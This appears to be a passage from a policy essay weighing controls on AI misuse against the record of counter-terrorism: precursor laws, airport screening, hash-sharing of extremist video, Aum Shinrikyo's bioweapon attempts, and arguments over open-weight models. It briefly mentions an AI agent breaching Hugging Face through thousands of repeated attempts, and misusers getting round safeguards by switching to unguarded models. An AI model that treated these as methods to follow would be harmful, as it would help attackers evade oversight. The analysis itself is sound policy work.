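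The December decision was reasonable by the same standard. A replacement already exists, so organisations can protect themselves without knowing how the attack works, while an attacker would gain a lot from the details. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) in July, had pointed out that the world was already moving to post-quantum methods, so this was an unusually good time for AI to get good at breaking codes.

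But rival researchers, including those outside the United States, also learn from the warning that there is something to find. Organisations have to decide how much to spend on an urgent switch without seeing the evidence, and the US government knows more about the weaknesses than most of the people they affect. Switching also doesn't protect encrypted messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored. If attackers rediscover the method before most organisations have switched, the warning will have come too late for the slowest, as happens with software patches.

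### Whether good AI beats bad AI

People who favour wide access to AI often argue that defenders' AI will beat attackers' AI. The claim is most convincing when defenders have models at least as good as the attackers', own the system they are protecting, and can change it quickly. Mozilla met these conditions with Firefox. A small hospital that depends on old equipment and outside suppliers does not meet all of them, even with the same model.

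The number of barriers an attacker has to get past also matters. Most intrusions require several steps, so the common saying that a defender must succeed every time and an attacker only once is misleading. If an attacker has to get past five independent barriers and each stops them half the time, a single attempt has about a 3% chance of success.

AI weakens this protection by making it easy to try again. An agent that makes 100 independent attempts against those five barriers has a 96% chance of getting through at least once. If defenders notice and stop it after ten attempts, the chance falls to 27%. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face breach failed, yet the agent still got in. AI that detects repeated attempts early may therefore help defenders more than AI that slightly strengthens each barrier.

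A defence against most cybercrime can be useful even if it is incomplete. A bank that blocks 99% of fraud still loses money to the rest, but it can compensate customers, change passwords and learn from the attacks. One Glasswing bank used Mythos Preview to help detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. If the transfer had gone through, the loss would have been serious but limited.

Some harms do not allow this kind of recovery. A company cannot make stolen secrets private again, and an attack on a power grid may kill people before engineers restore the supply. One attacker who released a contagious pathogen could infect people in countries that had nothing to do with the original failure. Defenders' AI might detect the outbreak and design a vaccine within days, but people would keep catching the disease while factories made the doses.

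## What counter-terrorism suggests, and where the comparison fails

Governments have tried for decades to stop small groups from killing large numbers of people, so both supporters and opponents of AI controls look to counter-terrorism for evidence. For a 2006 review, the criminologists Lum, Kennedy and Sherley searched more than 20,000 works on terrorism and found only seven rigorous evaluations of measures against it. Much of what people cite in the debate about AI is therefore case history, which can suggest how a control might fail but rarely how often.

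### Explosive precursors

A bomb-maker can learn chemistry from a book but still has to get the ingredients, called precursors, many of which have ordinary uses. In 2013, the European Union restricted the sale of some precursors to the public and set rules for reporting suspicious purchases. According to a European Parliament summary, the amount of these precursors on the market fell without significantly disrupting suppliers, while reports of suspicious purchases, disappearances and thefts increased.

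Terrorists still obtained the chemicals. According to European Sources Online, a database of EU documents, attackers used them in the vast majority of terrorist attacks in the EU after the law took effect. This presumably means bombings, since many attackers in those years used knives, guns or vehicles. The European Commission lists attacks with home-made explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon between 2015 and 2019. The EU then replaced the law with a stricter one, described in the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019). Nobody knows how many attacks the first law prevented, because the statistics don't include plotters who gave up for lack of chemicals.

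Hosted AI models can be controlled in much the same way. Like a shop, a provider can turn away suspicious customers and report the worst cases. Published weights are different because a model is not used up. A terrorist who wants to build a second bomb has to buy more chemicals and risk another report, but a downloaded model can help with any number of attacks, and its owner can give copies to others.

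Controls on materials still work against someone who has an open-weight model. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, notes that officials have traditionally watched for odd purchases and suspicious laboratory activity, and that AI does not remove the need for materials and laboratory work. AI mainly changes the early stage, because a plotter can ask a chatbot for information that once required specialist books or contacts. If the chatbot runs on the plotter's own computer, investigators may not notice anything until the plotter buys materials, which leaves them less time. Better open-weight models therefore make it more important to control chemicals and screen DNA orders.

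### Metal detectors and displacement

American airports began screening all passengers in January 1973. Some months later, TIME's *American Notes* reported that nobody had hijacked an American domestic flight for five months.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, the economists Enders and Sandler (1993) asked whether terrorists switched to other kinds of attack when a policy made one kind harder. Using quarterly counts of international attacks from 1968 to 1988, they estimated how different kinds of attack usually rose and fell in relation to one another, then tested whether the numbers shifted when a new policy began. Metal detectors reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. Stronger embassy defences led to fewer sieges and more assassinations.

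The 2006 review by Lum and colleagues pooled five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, hijackings fell by about 6.3 per period and other attacks rose by about 6.8. The change in the total was not statistically significant. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders similarly found a one-for-one switch to crimes such as kidnapping.

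These results are weaker than they look because four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they were largely counting the same attacks. Other attacks may also have increased for reasons unrelated to airports. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) cites a long line of crime research in which displacement is far from inevitable. Protecting one target sometimes reduces crime against others too.

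A count of attacks also doesn't measure how bad they were. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) note in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* that the kidnappings of the 1970s caused more casualties than the hijackings they replaced. By the end of the decade, hijackers had also found ways to get past the detectors.

Critics of AI safeguards expect the same kind of displacement, with misusers moving to less guarded models. Suppose a share d of the people whom a safeguard blocks switch to another model, where they do h times as much harm as they would have done with the first. The safeguard then prevents a share 1 − dh of the harm that the blocked people would have done. The table uses invented values.

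| Share who switch (d) | Harm with the substitute (h) | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Half as much | 60% |
| 80% | The same | 20% |
| 80% | One and a half times as much | −20% |

A safeguard can therefore be worthwhile even if most of the people it blocks go elsewhere, as long as the substitute is clearly worse. As the last row shows, a safeguard could also backfire if misusers moved from a hosted model, whose provider would eventually have caught them, to an equally capable one that nobody monitors.

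People who misuse AI can probably find a substitute more easily than hijackers could. A hijacker who turned to kidnapping had to plan a different crime, whereas someone Claude refuses can put the same question to another model within a minute. All American airports had to screen passengers, but some AI models have hardly any safeguards, and those models keep improving.

The detectors also had the advantage that passengers had almost no good reason to carry a gun on board, whereas most people who ask a model about viruses have a good reason to ask. They are more like the passengers in TIME's report whose loose change and spectacle hinges set off badly adjusted detectors.

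### Terrorist content online

In 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share a database of digital fingerprints, or hashes, of terrorist images and videos. Once one company had identified a video, the others could recognise copies automatically. After a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of his video in 24 hours, blocking 1.2 million before anyone could see them. The other 300,000 got through at first, partly because people kept editing the video.

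The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that counter-terrorism should aim to limit access to such material, because recruits now move from first contact to violence faster than they did 25 years ago. But removal also drives people to other services. Islamic State supporters who lost their Twitter accounts moved to the messaging service Telegram. When Telegram closed many of their channels in 2019, some moved to smaller services with few moderators.

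Each time they moved, they lost part of their audience. A recruiter wants strangers to see his videos, and fewer strangers use an obscure service. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with an attack needs no audience, so he loses only the difference in quality if he moves to a little-known model. This makes AI misuse harder to marginalize than propaganda.

Fingerprints are also of little use against a chatbot's answers. The model writes a new answer each time, so there is usually no earlier copy to match. Only the user sees the answer, so the public can't report it as they can a video. The provider has to judge each conversation as it happens, which is why AI companies rely on classifiers.

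Shared databases could still help control the models themselves. Sites such as Hugging Face could exchange fingerprints of copies with their safeguards removed. A small change to the weights would defeat exact matching, as editing did with the Christchurch video, so the sites would also need to recognise close variants.

AI providers could also tell one another about accounts they have closed, which would make it harder to split a dangerous project between several companies. But a mistake in a shared list of people does more damage than a mistake in a shared list of videos. A virologist banned by one company in error could lose access to every major model at once, so the scheme would need a quick way to appeal.

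### Bioterrorism and Aum Shinrikyo

Terrorists have rarely used biological weapons, and have usually failed when they tried. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Of these, only the anthrax letters sent to American journalists and politicians in 2001 killed anyone, causing five deaths. Another 24 incidents, classed as crimes rather than terrorism, killed one person in total.

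Other counts differ, probably because researchers disagree about whether to include threats, hoaxes and failed plots. *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 attacks between 1970 and 2019, while *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* counts 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020. A low death toll can also hide a lot of harm. In 1984, a religious group in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning, and none of them died. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) treats the case as a warning about what a small, motivated group can do with few resources.

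The record is only partly reassuring. Even if each attempt had a 7% chance of causing mass deaths, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 42 attempts. Many of the 42 were hoaxes or threats, so there were fewer real attempts and the true chance of success is even less certain.

The most ambitious attempt was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the apocalypse. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) studies the cult's weapons programmes using interviews with former members. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, describes a group with about 10,000 members in Japan and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a physician.

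Between 1990 and 1993, the cult made hundreds of tonnes of liquid meant to contain botulinum toxin, and a smaller quantity of anthrax material. It sprayed both around Tokyo and apparently harmed nobody. One member fell into a tank of the supposed toxin, nearly drowned, and showed no signs of poisoning. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a strain that could hurt anyone. Even with a harmful strain, it would probably have failed at a later stage.

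Aum did succeed with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin. Its attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people, according to CNAS (2011), the think tank that published the study by Danzig and colleagues. CNAS says Aum succeeded partly because the equipment and materials were readily available on the open market, which supports the case for controlling them.

An early RAND report suggested that AI might have helped with Aum's biological programme. It blamed the cult's failure with botulinum toxin on a poor understanding of the bacterium and said AI could "swiftly bridge such knowledge gaps", as TechRound reported. Better information might have revealed some of the mistakes, but a chatbot would have been of limited use to leaders who ignored their own test results. The cult tested the liquid on mice, which stayed healthy, and then sprayed it anyway.

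Aum also lacked practical skill. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that written instructions leave out much of what a successful team knows, some of which no single member could explain. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a plant in Kazakhstan, the staff had detailed protocols and samples but still took five years to produce the weapon. They could not fill the gaps in the protocols until scientists from the original institute came to work beside them, and they also had to adapt the process to the new site. A secret group would have even more trouble, because the secrecy that protects it from the police also makes it harder for members to learn from one another.

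*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on this obstacle. It cites a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and reports that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task.

Neither example settles the question. Chemistry depends less on practical skill than growing living organisms does, and accurate instructions do not guarantee a successful experiment. AI did not increase the number of novices who completed the central tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial, but Aum's head of biology was not a novice, and a model might have helped him more. AI has probably reduced the obstacles that stopped Aum, but there is little evidence that it has removed them.

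Aum did not order bacteria from legitimate collections, presumably because it feared that investigators could trace the order after an attack. It may have missed a usable strain as a result. Monitoring can therefore hinder even determined people by making them avoid the best source. Monitoring of hosted models can have the same effect, but no supplier monitors people who run a downloaded model themselves.

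Police collected samples in 1993, after neighbours complained about a foul smell, but did not test them until after the subway attack. The cult kept trying after each failure. An AI provider may make a similar mistake if it responds to a serious attempt to make a weapon only by closing the account.

The historical record is a poor guide to one important danger, an attack with a contagious pathogen. The two agents that Aum tried to spread do not normally pass from person to person, so the cult had to reach each victim directly. People infected with a contagious pathogen could spread it to others without any further action by the attacker.

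### Terrorists' preference for simple tools

In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published in the counter-terrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue that people overstate the danger because they look at what AI could do instead of what terrorists tend to choose. They use two earlier lists of what makes a technology attractive to violent groups. According to both, these groups prefer tools that are easy to get, simple and reliable. The Provisional IRA, for example, controlled many of its bombs with a cheap timer made to remind motorists about parking meters. Glazzard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested either list.

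They accept that AI can help terrorists produce propaganda and research targets faster, but find little evidence that it has given them new kinds of weapon. Earlier warnings make them cautious. In 2009, President Obama warned that terrorists might attack with "a few key strokes on the computer", yet nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist group. Meanwhile, terrorists have killed people with knives and vehicles. Islamic State ruled and taxed millions of people, but its chemical weapons remained crude.

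Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, agrees with most of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, they should like a powerful open-weight model without its safeguards. The user needs no account, and no company keeps a record or can cut off access.

This reply is only partly convincing, because the weapon may be complicated even if the chatbot describing it is simple. A terrorist who prefers easy methods will not start growing viruses just because the instructions are easier to get. The most powerful open-weight models are also hard to run privately. Hadley's argument works better for ordinary attacks, where a smaller model could help with planning and the weapons are already available.

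Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* reports that Islamic State trains people in person to use AI, and that the Nigerian group Boko Haram has used it to plan attacks and fix problems with weapons. The article argues that AI companies concentrate too much on weapons of mass destruction. Many conventional attacks fail because of incompetence or poor logistics, and AI can help terrorists overcome both. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly expects AI's effects on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

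Terrorists' preference for simple tools protects the public only while dangerous tools remain complicated. Islamic State started dropping small bombs from consumer drones once such drones were cheap and easy to fly. If AI agents and laboratory services make biological attacks as easy, sceptics should, by their own criteria, expect terrorists to take them up.

The sceptics' argument also applies mainly to terrorists. Criminals who hack for money can quickly see whether a new tool makes money, and states have the staff to learn difficult ones. Glazzard and colleagues themselves think that AI-assisted attacks by hostile states or organised criminals could be more likely and more damaging than AI-assisted terrorism.

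### Waiting for a small disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues against spending political effort on banning open-weight models in advance. He thinks free release will probably be unsustainable, but expects governments to learn this in time from a small disaster.

Alexander argues that people resist paying to prevent a disaster and then overreact when one happens, as they did with the September 11 attacks and COVID-19. He concludes that campaigners should save their influence for dangers whose first warning would come too late. He includes a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its plans until it was ready, but not misuse by criminals.

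His examples show that governments react strongly to very large disasters. The September 11 attacks killed almost 3,000 people and COVID-19 killed millions, so neither was the small warning his argument depends on. The anthrax letters support him better, since they strongly influenced American policy after only five deaths. The history of hijacking weakens his argument, because the United States tolerated frequent hijackings for years before it screened every passenger.

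Alexander next argues that hacking would do billions of dollars of damage before it threatened society as a whole, and that governments would act long before the internet collapsed. This is plausible, since the damage would probably build up over many attacks. But the response so far has been mild. The US House committees that cited the attack on South Korean banks mostly proposed limits that would not stop criminals, because they apply to how Americans use Chinese models.

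His argument about biology relies on the poor record of past attackers. AI would make them twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so the first sign might be an anthrax letter that killed two people instead of one. He expects governments to panic at that point and ban everything.

Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement. The first AI-assisted attack could then be a catastrophe. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm governments.

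The historical figures make his counterargument look stronger than he allows. One fatal bioterrorism incident in 43 years is a rate of about 0.023 a year. If AI made such incidents ten times as common, the rate would be about 0.23 a year. If the dangerous period between the two levels lasted a year and incidents occurred at random, the chance of no fatal warning in that period would be e^(−0.23), or about 79%. A failed attack or an arrest might also serve as a warning, but governments would be less likely to panic if nobody had died.

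Officials would also have to recognise the warning. Aum's sarin attack in Matsumoto came nine months before the one in Tokyo, but the police at first suspected a local resident whose wife was among the injured. If a future attacker used a model on a private computer, then destroyed the computer, investigators might never learn that AI was involved.

The most serious problem is that a ban would come too late for any model already released. Waiting is safe only if the small disaster happens before anyone publishes a model that could cause a large one. Alexander notes that open-weight models have stayed about six months behind closed ones, which gives closed developers some time to warn everyone. That time helps only if governments act on the developers' warnings, and his first premise is that they usually ignore them.

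Alexander's case also depends on the drawbacks of preventive action. He thinks a campaign to ban open weights would fail against a strong coalition and use up goodwill that safety advocates need for other purposes. He also thinks open weights might keep people from depending on a few companies, and wants to give that a chance. These are reasonable arguments against seeking a general ban, but they are weaker against narrower measures, such as testing a model's biological abilities before its developer publishes it. Alexander accepts policies that are good for other reasons even if they hamper open weights. His argument is fairly convincing for hacking, where societies can usually recover from the first disaster, but much less so for a contagious pathogen.

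### The costs of counter-terrorism

Counter-terrorism has also done great harm. Glazzard and colleagues recall that fear of terrorists getting weapons of mass destruction was a major part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members. Al-Qaeda in Iraq, one of the groups that grew out of the war, later used crude chlorine bombs.

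Some smaller operations also backfired. After the United States bombed Libya in 1986 in response to a terrorist attack, attacks on American and British interests rose sharply for three months, according to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler. The number of attacks returned to its previous level within about a year. Enders and Sandler found that the raid and the tougher American laws of that period had no noticeable long-term effect on terrorism against US interests.

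Governments could again act on frightening claims that few people can check, as they did over Iraq, although no AI control resembles a war. The best protection is to have outsiders test the claims. The AI Security Institute can run a model and publish how well it performs, whereas intelligence agencies could not let the public inspect their evidence about Iraq. The government did not meet that standard in June 2026, when it issued a secret order against Claude Fable 5 without publishing its reasons.

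Surveillance tends to grow beyond its original purpose. In 1973, TIME reported that airport searches for weapons were already leading to arrests for unrelated offences. After the September 11 attacks, the US National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' telephone calls, until a leak revealed the programme in 2013. A government oversight board later found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

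AI providers hold more intimate records than telephone companies do, because people tell chatbots about their health, their work and their political views. A classifier that searches conversations for weapons research could, with different training, search them for illegal drug use or criticism of a government. Strict limits on what providers look for and how long they keep data therefore help make safeguards acceptable, even though they will let some misuse go unnoticed.

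A major attack would make such limits harder to defend. According to Breaking Defense, an attack involving AI could lead to compulsory data collection and restrictions on distributing models. Frightened politicians writing rules in a few days are likely to make them broader than they would have beforehand, which is another reason not to wait for a small disaster.

Spending on one danger also takes money from others. The Copenhagen Consensus, a project that compares the costs and benefits of public policies, estimated in 2008 that international terrorism killed about 420 people a year on average, while more than 30,000 died annually on American roads. Such averages are a fair argument against expensive measures to prevent small attacks, but they are little help in estimating the risk of a pandemic started by bioterrorists, which could kill millions even after decades of almost no deaths from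 bioterrorism.

Emergency measures are easier to introduce than to remove. Airports began limiting liquids in hand luggage after the police uncovered a plot in 2006, and many still had the limits almost 20 years later. Legislators could give AI controls an expiry date and renew only those that had proved useful. To judge this, they would need figures that providers seldom publish, including how many legitimate users each safeguard blocked and how many misusers moved to another model.
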